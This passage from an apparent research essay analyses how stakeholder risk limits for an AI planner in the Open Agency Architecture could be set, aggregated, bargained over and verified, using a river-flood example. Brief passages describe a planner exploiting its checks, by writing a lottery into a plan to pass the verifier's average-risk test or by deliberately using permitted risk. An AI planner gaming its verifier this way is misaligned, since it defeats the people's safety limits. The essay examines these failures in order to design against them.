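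The other four teams work on subjects related to the decision: law, formal models of society, privacy and research organisations. O'Keefe leads the law team, and Edelman and his colleague Ryan Lowe lead the team on formal models of society. The privacy work could matter if a public body sets the limit, because that body would need to check a developer's certificate without seeing trade secrets. The team on research organisations was based at the Centre for Future Generations, which has since handed its work on advanced AI to a new body called Arq, as it announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*.

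### Rules and company policies

Developers and governments have been setting thresholds for AI, but these are mostly capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) explains the difference. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, an AI system might not be allowed to raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold is something the system can do that triggers precautions or a halt, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon.

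They considered risk thresholds better founded than capability thresholds but harder to use, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They advised companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. Ultimately, they thought regulators should set the risk thresholds.

Companies and governments have largely adopted the capability thresholds but skipped the step that was supposed to justify them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say at what point severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, but they could define that point without giving a probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by Berkeley researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recommends thresholds for particular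 dangers. It advises aiming for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, since the evidence is thin and the systems change quickly.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers who sign it must say in advance how they will decide whether each major risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They must also justify their criteria, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. They may include risk estimates in the tiers but don't have to. The developer proposes the standard for its own products and the regulator reviews it, but neither has to name a tolerated probability. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, similarly makes large developers publish their thresholds for catastrophic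 capabilities but doesn't prescribe a probability.

Company policies follow the same pattern. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On an F-N curve, this would give the number of deaths but not the frequency. xAI's framework of August 2025 does contain rates, including a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of certain forbidden questions. But this is a rate of answers in a test, and converting it into a chance of harm requires knowing who asks such questions and what they do next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that they generally failed to define tolerances in numbers. One company scored 0% for the way it set its tolerance, because the paper found no sign that the company had consulted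 the public or regulators.

A verifier couldn't use most of these thresholds, because knowing that a model can write dangerous software isn't enough to estimate the probability that a given plan will flood a house. Capability thresholds are reasonable while nobody can estimate the risks well, but a company that uses them has still accepted some level of risk. Because it hasn't said what that level is, outsiders can't easily object that it is too high.

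Surveys don't fill the gap, because researchers more often ask people how likely a disaster is than what likelihood they would accept. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. That figure is an estimate of the risk, and by Fischhoff's objection to Starr, the fact that many of these researchers went on working in the field doesn't show that they find 5% acceptable. A useful survey about tolerance would have to define the limit as fully as a safety specification does and state the benefits on offer.

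### People who cannot take part

Some of the people at risk haven't been born yet, so they can't answer a survey or sit in an assembly. A flood wall built under this year's plan may fail in 60 years, when most of the people living behind it will have been born after it was built. Kolly and Segerie included future people among the possible stakeholders. Dalrymple suggested assemblies and elected representatives, but both consist of people alive today.

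Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers wouldn't work, because nobody knows how many there will be, and on most guesses they would outvote everyone now living. Giving a trustee a fixed share of the votes on their behalf seems more practical. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, a trustee with 21 votes out of 100 could block the loosest of four limits but couldn't impose the strictest one. The trustee would still have to guess what future residents want. They will probably want dry houses, but it's harder to guess how they would weigh floods against harvests.

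A simpler protection is to give the specification a distant end date, so that later harms count the same as earlier ones. Plans that can't be undone deserve particular suspicion, because they take away the only power future people would have, which is to change the limit.

### Revising the limit

Any limit will need revising, and separating how a risk is estimated from whether people accept it helps to decide what to change. Suppose a home floods in the first year under a plan with a certified bound of 1 in 1,000. This may be bad luck, but it is also some evidence that the models are wrong, so the engineers should re-examine them and recalculate the bound. Making the limit stricter would not fix a faulty model, and the verifier might wrongly certify the next plan at 1 in 100,000. But if the residents have seen what a flood does to a family and no longer think 1 in 1,000 is tolerable, the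 limit should change even if the models are perfect.

Dobbe and colleagues' point about dissent applies here. Reviewing a limit on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three years, stops it from staying in force merely because nobody has looked at it. Residents also need a way to force an earlier review, because the people who find the limit intolerable may be too few to win a vote.

Loosening a limit should take longer than tightening it. The farmers will ask for a looser limit when they can see a profitable plan that the current limit just rules out. They would be much less tempted if a looser limit applied only to plans proposed at least a year after the change. Tightening can be quick because the verifier has already recorded each plan's bound, so checking the plans against a new limit takes no new proof. If the limit falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 in April, plan C fails at once. But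 the reservoir may already have been filled under plan C, and stopping the plan suddenly could be more dangerous than finishing it. The authority that tightens a limit must therefore also say how to wind down running plans and how much risk is allowed in the process.

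## Should the number differ from one stakeholder to another?

The people along the river will give different numbers if asked for a limit. For example, the farmers might tolerate a 1 in 100 chance that a home floods in a year, while the town might tolerate only 1 in 10,000. How to respond depends on why their limits differ.

### Why people name different limits

Being less exposed to a risk can explain why some people accept a looser limit, but it isn't a reason to adopt one. If the farmhouses stand on a hill, the farmers lose nothing by accepting a loose limit. But the verifier already takes exposure into account when it calculates how likely each home is to flood. A house on the hill and a house by the ford can therefore share a limit, and more plans will be ruled out because of the risk to the house by the ford.

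People also stand to lose different amounts. In the same flood, a couple who can carry their furniture upstairs may lose a carpet, while a man who uses a wheelchair in a ground-floor flat may drown. This justifies different protection, but a good specification can provide most of it without asking each person for their own risk limit. If it sets separate limits for damp, for water in the living space and for death, the man gets stricter protection, because the same water is more likely to kill him and so to exceed the limit for death.

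Stakeholders may also want different limits because they hold different beliefs about the risk. Suppose the town suspects there is sand under the levee and thinks the engineers' risk figures are ten times too low. It asks for a limit of 1 in 10,000 but would accept 1 in 1,000 if it trusted the models. The review panel should address this by adding a model with sand to the credal set. If it also adopts the stricter limit, it counts the same worry twice.

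Two households with identical homes, losses and beliefs may still disagree, because one of them cares more about the worst case. Ordinary expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome, its utility, by its probability and adds up the results. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adds a risk function r, which gives the weight a person attaches to a benefit that arrives with probability p. In her example, someone has a dull job worth 4 and an offer from a start-up. The start-up will turn out to be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would just prefer it. A cautious person with r(p) = p² starts from the guaranteed 1 and adds each further improvement, weighted by the square of the chance of getting it:

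1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) = 3.1001

This is less than 4, so the cautious person keeps the dull job. Buchak considers both choices rational.

Caution of this kind has little effect on the limits a person would name. Suppose a household gains 1 from a plan if its home stays dry and loses 999 if it floods. An expected-utility maximiser would accept a flood risk of up to 1 in 1,000. With r(p) = p², the household would accept up to about 1 in 2,000, or half as much. A hundredfold difference would take something like r(p) = p¹⁰⁰, which would make a 99% chance of a prize worth only about 37% of the prize. A milder function could also produce that difference if it dropped steeply just below certainty, as it might for someone who values certainty very highly. But most of the gap between the farmers and the town probably comes from what each group stands to gain and lose.

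Buchak argues that if you know which risks somebody is willing to take, you should choose for them as they would choose for themselves, and if you don't know, you should be cautious. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether it is a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful, while ice is safe but helps less. Buchak thinks you should choose ice, even if you would risk heat on yourself, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Her default is the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She wouldn't count a woman who never drives for fear of an accident as reasonable in this sense. She also thinks that learning that most people would take the risk shouldn't change your mind if you know that a sizeable minority wouldn't.

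Buchak uses this rule to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Weithman (2025) points out in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak's argument also assumes that people choosing the terms of a society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. The advice about the shoulder doesn't need that assumption, and it supports a strict default for residents whose attitudes nobody has recorded.

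### A limit for each home or one for the whole plan

A common limit restricts the chance that a plan crosses anyone's boundary. The alternative is to give each person or group i a limit of their own:

P(the plan crosses i's boundary) ≤ pᵢ, for every i.

With separate limits, the farmers' tolerance applies only to their own farms and cannot increase the risk to the town. A plan with a 1 in 200 chance of flooding a farm and a 1 in 50,000 chance of flooding the town would meet both groups' limits. It would fail a common limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the only people it seriously endangers have accepted the danger. Separate limits also fit the idea of a boundary well, since the farmers have in a sense agreed to let theirs be crossed.

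The best argument for equal limits is that an AI searching for profitable plans may well shift risk onto whoever has the loosest limit. If residents of one street accept a 1 in 100 chance of flooding and everyone else accepts only 1 in 10,000, the most profitable permitted plan may well send the water down that street. Its residents may have accepted a looser limit because they are used to floods or needed the money. Stakeholders also can't have different limits for the failure of a shared levee or water supply, because it would affect all of them.

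However, an equal limit gives at least some people a level of protection they would not have chosen. For example, a family that would accept more risk in return for cheap water does not benefit from a rule that forbids that exchange.

A reasonable compromise would be a common limit that adults may loosen for their own homes, up to a ceiling, as long as they can change their minds before the next plan. The ceiling would matter most in homes with children, who haven't agreed to the extra risk. Britain's limits similarly allow workers ten times as much risk as the public.

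### Rules for combining tolerances

For the levee, somebody has to turn several numbers into one. In his 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for ways to handle "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences. Here is what four simple rules do with 1 in 100 from the farmers and 1 in 10,000 from the town:

| Rule | Combined limit | Riskiest plan allowed |
|---|---|---|
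| Strictest limit | 1 in 10,000 | B |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 1,000 | C |
| Ordinary average | About 1 in 200 | C |
| Loosest limit | 1 in 100 | D |

Using the loosest limit lets the group most willing to take risks decide for everyone. Using the ordinary average is nearly as bad, because even if the town named a limit of one in a billion, the average would still be about 1 in 200.

Suppose each group wants the final limit to be as close as possible to its own. If the strictest limit wins, nobody gains by lying about the limit they want. The town already has the limit it wants, and the farmers could only make the result stricter, which would move it further from theirs. But any household can veto every plan by naming a limit of zero.

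The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two limits, rewards exaggeration, although it seems like a fair compromise because it averages the number of zeros. If the town claims to tolerate only 1 in a million, the mean falls to 1 in 10,000, which is what the town wanted. The farmers could respond by claiming not to mind a certain flood, which would bring the mean back to 1 in 1,000. The town could then claim 1 in 100 million and return it to 1 in 10,000. A probability can't go above 1 but can be as close to zero as anyone likes, so the cautious side can always get the limit it wants by exaggerating enough. If either side answers exactly zero, the mean is zero, which rules out every plan that carries any risk.

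Restricting answers to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 would remove the veto but not the incentive to exaggerate. The town could still name the strictest permitted number, which would lower the limit to about 1 in 3,200 and rule out plan C. The geometric mean also depends on the number of stakeholders. If the town split into two councils that each named 1 in 10,000, the limit would tighten to about 1 in 2,150 and plan C would fail, even though nobody had changed their mind.

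The median, the middle number when the limits are put in order, needs a third stakeholder. Suppose a boatyard tolerates 1 in 500. That is the middle number, so it becomes the limit, and plan C may run. The town can't improve the result by naming one in a billion, because 1 in 500 would still be in the middle. It could move the median only by naming a limit looser than 1 in 500, which would make the result worse for the town. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based rules for choosing numerical thresholds because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

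Using the median prevents any single stakeholder from vetoing everything, but it also removes the town's protection. If the boatyard agreed with the farmers on 1 in 100, plan D could run however strongly the town objected, even though the town's homes are the ones that would flood. Buchak's point about the shoulder applies here, since a majority's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify imposing it on a large minority that rejects it.

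A stricter cutoff would help. The rule could take the loosest limit that at least 90% of the river's 200 households accept. Households would still gain nothing by lying, and it would take 21 of them to block a limit. Dong and colleagues prove that such threshold rules are the only ones that evaluate each option independently, treat all voters alike and all options alike, and never reject an option because it has gained support. Their weakness is that a group just too small to block a limit, such as the 20 lowest homes, has no power on its own.

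### Veto budgets

In their work for ARIA's project "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", Dong and colleagues address this weakness by giving larger groups more power to block options. They describe the method as a game in which each voter has a small budget to spend on removing options they find unacceptable.

In the simplest version, everyone has the same budget. With 100 residents and four possible limits, each resident's budget is just under 4% of what is needed to block one option, so blocking the loosest limit takes 26 residents who reject it and rank it last. But this version can permit options that most people reject. Doubling everyone's budget ensures that every permitted option has the support of at least half the voters, but 13 residents can then block the loosest limit. The rule that Dong and colleagues prefer, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, keeps this guarantee without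 doubling every small group's power, which is why it took 21 residents to block that limit in the earlier vote.

If everyone else completely opposes a group of s voters out of n, the preferred rule lets the group block up to s/(n − s) of the options. Out of 100 residents, one can block about 1% of the options, 10 can block about 11%, and 40 can block about 67%, so no single resident can veto everything. This rule seems better for setting a limit on risk than using either the median or the strictest limit, although the paper doesn't show that people would have reason to vote honestly.

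The researchers also tested a version that compares the remaining options head to head and removes those that lose. On the data on kidney transplant priorities, this left little more than one option. Such a selective rule would leave the stakeholders on the river with little to bargain over.

A safety specification may also contain several limits, each of which can vary continuously. Dong and colleagues' definitions cover such options, but computing the whole permitted set remains an open problem.

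Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing what to measure and its threshold together. Voting on the two separately can produce a limit that nobody proposed. Suppose one group wants a limit of 1 in 50 on any water in the house, another wants 1 in 5,000 on any water, and a third wants 1 in 1,000 on water in the living space. A majority prefers to count any water, and the median number is 1 in 1,000, so the limit becomes 1 in 1,000 on any water in the house.

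### When stakeholders believe different models

All these rules assume that people agree on what a plan would do, but the Open Agency Architecture doesn't require this. In a reply that Kolly and Segerie published, Dalrymple wrote that the architecture would collect separate goals "and even differing world-models" from stakeholders and then apply a bargaining solution. Economists have known since the 1970s that combining both beliefs and values is much harder than combining either alone.

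Suppose a plan would bring each bank of the river a gain worth 5. Everyone agrees it has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding one of the banks, which would bring that bank a loss of 1,500. People on the west bank are 90% sure the east bank would flood, and people on the east bank are 90% sure the west bank would. Each group therefore puts its own risk at 1 in 1,000 and its expected loss at 1.5, so both vote for the plan. But together they gain 10 and have an expected loss of 15, whichever bank would flood.

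Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The two sides agree on the plan only because their differences in beliefs and in interests cancel out, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) explains. The Pareto principle requires society to prefer whatever everyone prefers, and so to approve the plan. A planner that used one set of probabilities and gave both banks equal weight would reject it.

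Changing the weights doesn't solve the general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that meet four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- If all members share a belief, the group adopts it.
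- The group never chooses an option if another would be better for some members, by their own lights, and worse for none.

They proved that only a dictatorship over beliefs meets all four, meaning that the group always adopts one particular member's beliefs. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar result by requiring a group's preferences to be as consistent as a rational individual's. With a weak version of the Pareto principle and some technical conditions, only dictatorial rules remain. With a strong version, no rule works unless the members all have the same probabilities or all have the same utilities.

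One way out is to weaken the Pareto principle. Mongin (2016) objects in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the principle doesn't distinguish between people who agree for the same reasons and people who agree for different ones. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the principle only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society can then use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and another of their values. In the example, the banks disagree about where the water would go, so their votes no longer bind the planner, and it can reject the plan.

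Stakeholders should share their evidence before anyone combines their opinions, even if they already agree on a probability. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses cases in which people agree only because each has different private information, a problem known as complementary ignorance. Suppose the dam keeper has seen a crack in the gate and a farmer has seen water seeping through the levee. Each puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 1,000, but if each knew what the other had seen, both might say 1 in 50.

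Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also wants the group to learn from evidence as a rational individual would. He proves that, under a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity condition, the group can do this only by averaging values in the ordinary way and combining beliefs geometrically. If one expert gives sand under the levee a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, while the geometric method gives about 5%. A stakeholder who claims to be certain that there is no sand makes the whole group ignore the possibility, so dangerous plans become easier to approve, which is the opposite of the effect of a zero limit.

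Another option is to agree on the model and combine only what people want. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses voting methods to choose a policy for people who have different goals but share the same model of how actions affect the world. For the river, this would mean settling the dispute about the banks before bargaining begins, which may be impossible when there is little evidence.

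The verifier has an easier task than a group that must rank every plan, because it doesn't need a single group probability. It can put both banks' models in the credal set and require a plan to pass under each. Suppose every household has a limit of 1 in 1,000. If each bank checked only its own homes with its own model, the plan would barely pass. But under the other bank's model, those homes face a risk of almost 1 in 100, so the plan fails. People can therefore have different limits for their own homes, but the verifier should check every home against every admitted model. The review panel would still have to keep out eccentric models, since either bank's model could block plans for both.

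## How does a tighter limit change the benefits that stakeholders can bargain for?

A tighter limit leaves the farmers and the town with fewer plans to bargain over, and the plans it removes are often the most profitable. Each group's loss depends on which plan they would have agreed on under the looser limit, so we need a rule for finding that plan.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two parties who can both gain from a deal. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. On the river this means doing nothing, so both groups score zero. The rule multiplies the farmers' gain over the disagreement point by the town's, and chooses the plan with the largest product. The products are 4 for plan A, 12 for B, 28 for C and 30 for D.

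Multiplying has a practical advantage over adding. The farmers might measure their gains in tonnes of wheat and the town in pounds, and nobody has to decide how many pounds a tonne is worth. Doubling the farmers' scale doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Nash proved that if the parties can also agree on lotteries between plans, his is the only rule that meets four conditions:

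- It never picks a plan if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other.
- The choice doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its gains.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Removing a plan that would not have won doesn't change the winner.

The Open Agency Architecture doesn't specify which bargaining rule to use, but Nash's is an obvious candidate. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats it as the benchmark for AI agents that propose how to divide resources such as radio spectrum among stakeholders.

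### What each tightening costs

Nash's rule gives these results on the river:

| Limit | Winning plan | Product of gains | Farmers' gain | Town's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 1 in 100 | D | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | C | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | B | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | A | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Tightening the limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the farmers' benefit by 3 and raises the town's by 1, so the town would have a reason to ask for the tighter limit even if it didn't mind floods. The next step lowers the farmers' benefit by another 3 and the town's by 1, and the last lowers the farmers' by 2 and the town's by 1.

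With each step, the same gain in safety also requires giving up more benefit. For the farmers, lowering the chance of a flood by 1 in 10,000 reduces their benefit by about 0.03 in the first step, 0.33 in the second and 2.2 in the third.

These losses depend on the bargaining rule. Under an egalitarian rule, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, the stakeholders would choose plan C even without a limit, so nobody would lose anything from a limit of 1 in 1,000. But that rule requires somebody to compare a gain in tonnes with a gain in pounds.

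### The shadow price of safety

The shadow price of a limit is how much more the parties could gain for each small amount by which it is loosened. The river has only four plans, so we can read the costs off a table. A real planner might search through millions of plans, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes how it can find the price as it goes. The planner stops treating the limit as a strict rule and looks for the plan with the highest value of:

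gain − λ × (risk − limit)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on risk. After each round, the planner updates it:

new λ = old λ + step size × (risk − limit)

The penalty on risk rises when the current plan exceeds the risk limit and falls when the plan is below it, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the penalty never goes below zero.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 2,000 and we can add the two groups' gains, so that plans A to D total 4, 7, 11 and 13. Plan D scores highest when λ is zero. At 1,000, C scores highest with 10, leaving out the constant term for the limit, which is the same for every plan. C is still too risky, so λ rises. At 5,000, B beats C by 6.5 to 6 and its risk is below the limit, so λ falls. It settles near 4,444, where B and C tie. Moving from B to C adds 4 to the total gain and 9 in 10,000 to the risk, so each extra 1 in 10,000 of risk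 is worth about 0.44 in total gain.

A quicker method works when there is only one limit. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) starts with one penalty for risk that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly narrows the gap. The paper applies this method to planning Mars landings, where mission operators already use limits of this kind. They required landing success probabilities of at least 91% and 96% when deciding whether to correct the course of the Spirit and Opportunity rovers.

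A shadow price measures the cost of the limit, not the value of keeping a home dry. If a new crop makes plan C more profitable, the shadow price rises even though a flood is no worse than before.

A planner that maximises gains under a limit may also deliberately use the risk it is permitted to increase those gains. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two actions. One has no cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the planner only has to be safe 25% of the time, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to toss a coin between the two, so half the time it chooses the action that always fails. Similarly, a river planner whose plan is below its risk limit might let a home flood in some rare kind of weather to save water.

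Schmid and colleagues address this by counting costs only in runs that stay safe. They tested this method on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target at least 60% of the time. Under the usual method, the robot sometimes gave up to save power. Their method removed the reward for giving up, and the average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7. In the river example, the bargaining solver could ignore anything a plan gains in runs where a home floods.

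### A limit fixed before the bargain

So far, we have assumed that the limit is set before the two groups bargain. They could instead bargain over the limit itself, or have no limit and subtract the risk from the gains of whoever bears it. To compare these designs, we assume that the gains in the table exclude the harm from floods.

A limit fixed in advance protects everyone along the river, including people who aren't part of the talks, and it doesn't loosen when water becomes more profitable. However, it can block a deal that both groups want. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, plan B runs, although plan C would raise the farmers' benefit by 3 and the town's by 1. C's extra risk is 9 in 10,000, so the town would prefer C unless it counted a flooded home as a loss of more than about 1,100 on its own benefit scale.

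A fixed limit also restricts what a powerful party can get. To account for unequal bargaining power, we can use each group's share of that power as an exponent on its gain before multiplying the gains together. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) studies a bargain of this kind between humans and an AI. As the AI's share approaches 100%, the outcome approaches the deal the AI likes best among those humans would still accept. In the river example without a limit, the town needs about 56% of the bargaining power to get plan C rather than D. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, C is the best permitted plan for both groups, so bargaining power doesn't affect the choice.

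### Bargaining over the limit

If the groups negotiate the limit and the plan together, with doing nothing as the fallback, the limit has no effect, because they agree on plan D and set a limit that allows it.

The result changes if a limit is already in force and stays in force when talks fail. If that limit is 1 in 10,000, the fallback is plan B, which gives the farmers 4 and the town 3. Compared with B, plan D gives the farmers 6 more but the town no more, so the product of their gains is zero. Plan C gives the farmers 3 more and the town 1 more, so it wins with a product of 3. Starting from a limit of 1 in 100,000 also leads to C. The town therefore does better with a limit it can trade away than with no limit, and the groups can still agree on plan C, which a fixed limit would have blocked.

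But this protects only the people who bargain. A town council might accept plan C in return for lower water bills, even if the 20 lowest homes bear nearly all of the extra risk. The fallback also has to be secure, as Critch pointed out about bargaining in general. If the farmers can run plan D when the talks fail, the town has nothing to trade.

Unequal power is more harmful here than under a fixed limit. Suppose the fallback is plan B and the groups can also agree on a lottery between C and D. If the groups have equal power, they choose C with certainty. If the farmers have 90% of the power, the weighted rule gives D an 80% chance, and the town's expected gain over its fallback drops from 1 to 0.2.

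Dalrymple's 2024 call for proposals didn't say whether a risk threshold that people had deliberated about would then be open to bargaining.

### Pricing the risk

Without a limit, each group can subtract its expected loss from its gain. Suppose only the town's homes can flood. The plan that wins under Nash's rule then depends on how large a loss the town considers a flooded home to be, measured on the same scale as its gains:

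| Loss from a flooded home | Winning plan |
|---|---|
| Below about 22 | D |
| About 22 to 2,400 | C |
| About 2,400 to 21,000 | B |
| About 21,000 to 200,000 | A |

Above 200,000, every plan leaves the town worse off than doing nothing, so there is no deal.

If the losses are accurate, this design doesn't block any deal that both groups want. It also gives the town some minimum protection, because Nash's rule never picks a plan that leaves either party worse off than the disagreement point. If the town counts a flood as a loss of more than 300, it will reject plan D however large the harvest. But with a smaller loss, the design has the same weakness as Huemer's finite weight for violations. At a loss of 200, the rule picks plan C, and the town's net gain is 3.8. If a new crop then raises the farmers' gain under D from 10 to 30, the rule picks D, which lowers the town's net gain to 1 and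 makes its flood risk ten times as high.

Somebody also has to put a figure on the loss. For deaths, governments often use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases this on what people would pay to reduce a risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the department's figure for 2025.

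The main objection is that how much people will pay depends on their wealth. A poor family may offer less than a rich one for the same reduction in risk because it needs the money for food. If the river's planner used each household's figure, it would tend to send the water towards the poor. A single figure for everyone avoids this, but still reflects how rich people are on average. The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and it has since risen with prices and real incomes.

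Asking what people would pay to avoid a risk also seems wrong when somebody else wants to impose it. If others should not cross a boundary uninvited, it is better to ask how much the people inside would have to receive to accept the risk. That amount could be much higher, since it isn't limited by their savings.

A price is also easy to remove from the calculation. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that, in January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency was dropping its practice of counting the monetary value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. If a river authority similarly stopped putting a price on flood damage, the solver would treat a flooded home as costing nothing and choose plan D.

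HSE's approach, which sets a fixed limit and counts risk below it as a loss, is probably best. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a flood counted as a loss of 3,000, bargaining would lead to B rather than C, even though C meets the limit. This would still block some deals that both groups want, but only those that exceed the limit.

### A lottery between plans

In the Open Agency Architecture, the bargaining solver can choose between plans at random. davidad suggested taking the random numbers from a public source whose results anyone can check, such as drand, so that nobody could secretly rig the choice.

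Suppose the limit is 1 in 2,000, so that only plans A and B pass. B wins with a product of 12. Now consider a lottery that picks C with a probability of 4 in 9 and B otherwise. Its average risk is:

(4/9 × 1/1,000) + (5/9 × 1/10,000) = 1/2,000

The lottery meets the limit exactly. It raises the farmers' expected gain from 4 to about 5.3 and the town's from 3 to about 3.4, so the product of the two gains rises to about 18.4. But if the lottery picks C, the plan carried out has twice the permitted risk.

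Ono and colleagues begin their paper with nearly the same problem. A driver may take a risk of at most 1%. One path costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while the other costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average cost of 15 and a risk of exactly 1%. The researchers prove that with one limit, a planner minimising its expected cost never needs to mix more than two plans. Each further limit can add one more plan to the mixture.

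The case for applying the limit before the draw starts from the formal definition of a plan, which allows random choices of action. A lottery between B and C is therefore itself a plan, and its probability of flooding a home is 1 in 2,000. The verifier already averages over the weather within each model, so treating a random number differently from a storm may seem arbitrary. Before the draw, the residents face no more risk than the limit allows, and both groups expect to gain.

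The case for applying the limit after the draw is that somebody can still act on the result. Once the draw has picked C, everyone knows that the plan about to run has a risk of 1 in 1,000, and B is still available. A storm is different because there may be no safe option left by the time it arrives. In davidad's design, the stakeholders also review the plan after the solver has chosen it, so they would be asked to approve a plan that breaks their own limit.

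Averaging would even allow a plan that is certain to flood a home, as long as the lottery picked that plan only once in 2,000 draws and picked doing nothing the rest of the time. It seems absurd for an authority to flood a home because of a random number. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows a milder version of the problem in a simple simulation. A policy that met a limit on average damage by choosing at random caused very different amounts of damage between runs, while a policy that had to keep every run within the limit always caused the same amount.

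For boundaries, applying the limit after the draw seems right to me only if it also covers random choices inside a plan.

The verifier would have to check that the risk stays within the limit for every result of the plan's own random choices. Otherwise, the planner could write the lottery into the plan's first morning and still pass the test.

This rule gives up some benefit. In one of Ono and colleagues' route-planning problems, randomising cut the expected path length from 130.8 to 104.2 under a 2% limit. But across 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles, it helped in only 37, and often only slightly. The river lottery gains so much because there is no plan between B and C. A planner with more plans to choose from could probably find one with a risk near 1 in 2,000 and get much of the benefit without randomising.

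Avoiding random choices also makes an AI easier to predict. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best plan without random choices can take far more computing. McMahan's method quickly finds near-best plans for several kinds of limit, although it doesn't work for general limits on the probability of exceeding a budget.

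### Plans just over the limit

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the planner finds a new plan that would bring each group a gain of 30, with a certified risk bound of 1 in 990. The product of the gains is 900, but the verifier rejects the plan because its bound exceeds the limit, and plan C runs instead, with a product of 28. The rejected plan might be safer than plan C, since its true risk may be well below its bound.

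A sharp cutoff like this gives the farmers good reason to look for a better proof, which is harmless, but also to argue for a more convenient river model or a narrower definition of a flooded home. They could also avoid the cutoff almost entirely by using a lottery, if the limit applied to the average risk before the draw. The lottery could give the new plan a chance of about 98.9%, with plan B otherwise, and the risk would still average 1 in 1,000.

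Making exceptions for very beneficial plans, the obvious remedy, would weaken the limit because each exception sets a precedent for how much extra risk a given benefit justifies. If a gain of 30 justifies a risk of 1 in 990, somebody will soon ask what gain justifies 1 in 900. The limit would then no longer protect people from a sufficiently beneficial plan, and that protection was the main reason to have a limit.

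A plan that narrowly misses the limit should usually go back to the planner. Holding slightly less water in June might lower the bound on its risk from 1 in 990 to 1 in 1,000 with very little loss to the farmers. The cutoff does the most harm when nobody can adjust a plan by small amounts, for example when the choice is whether to build a second dam. The authority could then reconsider the limit under the slower procedure for loosening it, and apply any new limit to every later plan as well.

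Below the limit, where the verifier gives a safer plan no credit, pricing the remaining risk would help, as would the ALARP rule.

A similar problem arises after a violation. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that once a planner has broken a limit on probability, further damage doesn't count against it. If the specification covers only whether at least one home floods, the planner has no reason to save a second home after the first has flooded. It would have a reason to save the second if the bargain counted every flooded home as a loss.

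## Can many small permitted risks add up to one that should not be permitted?

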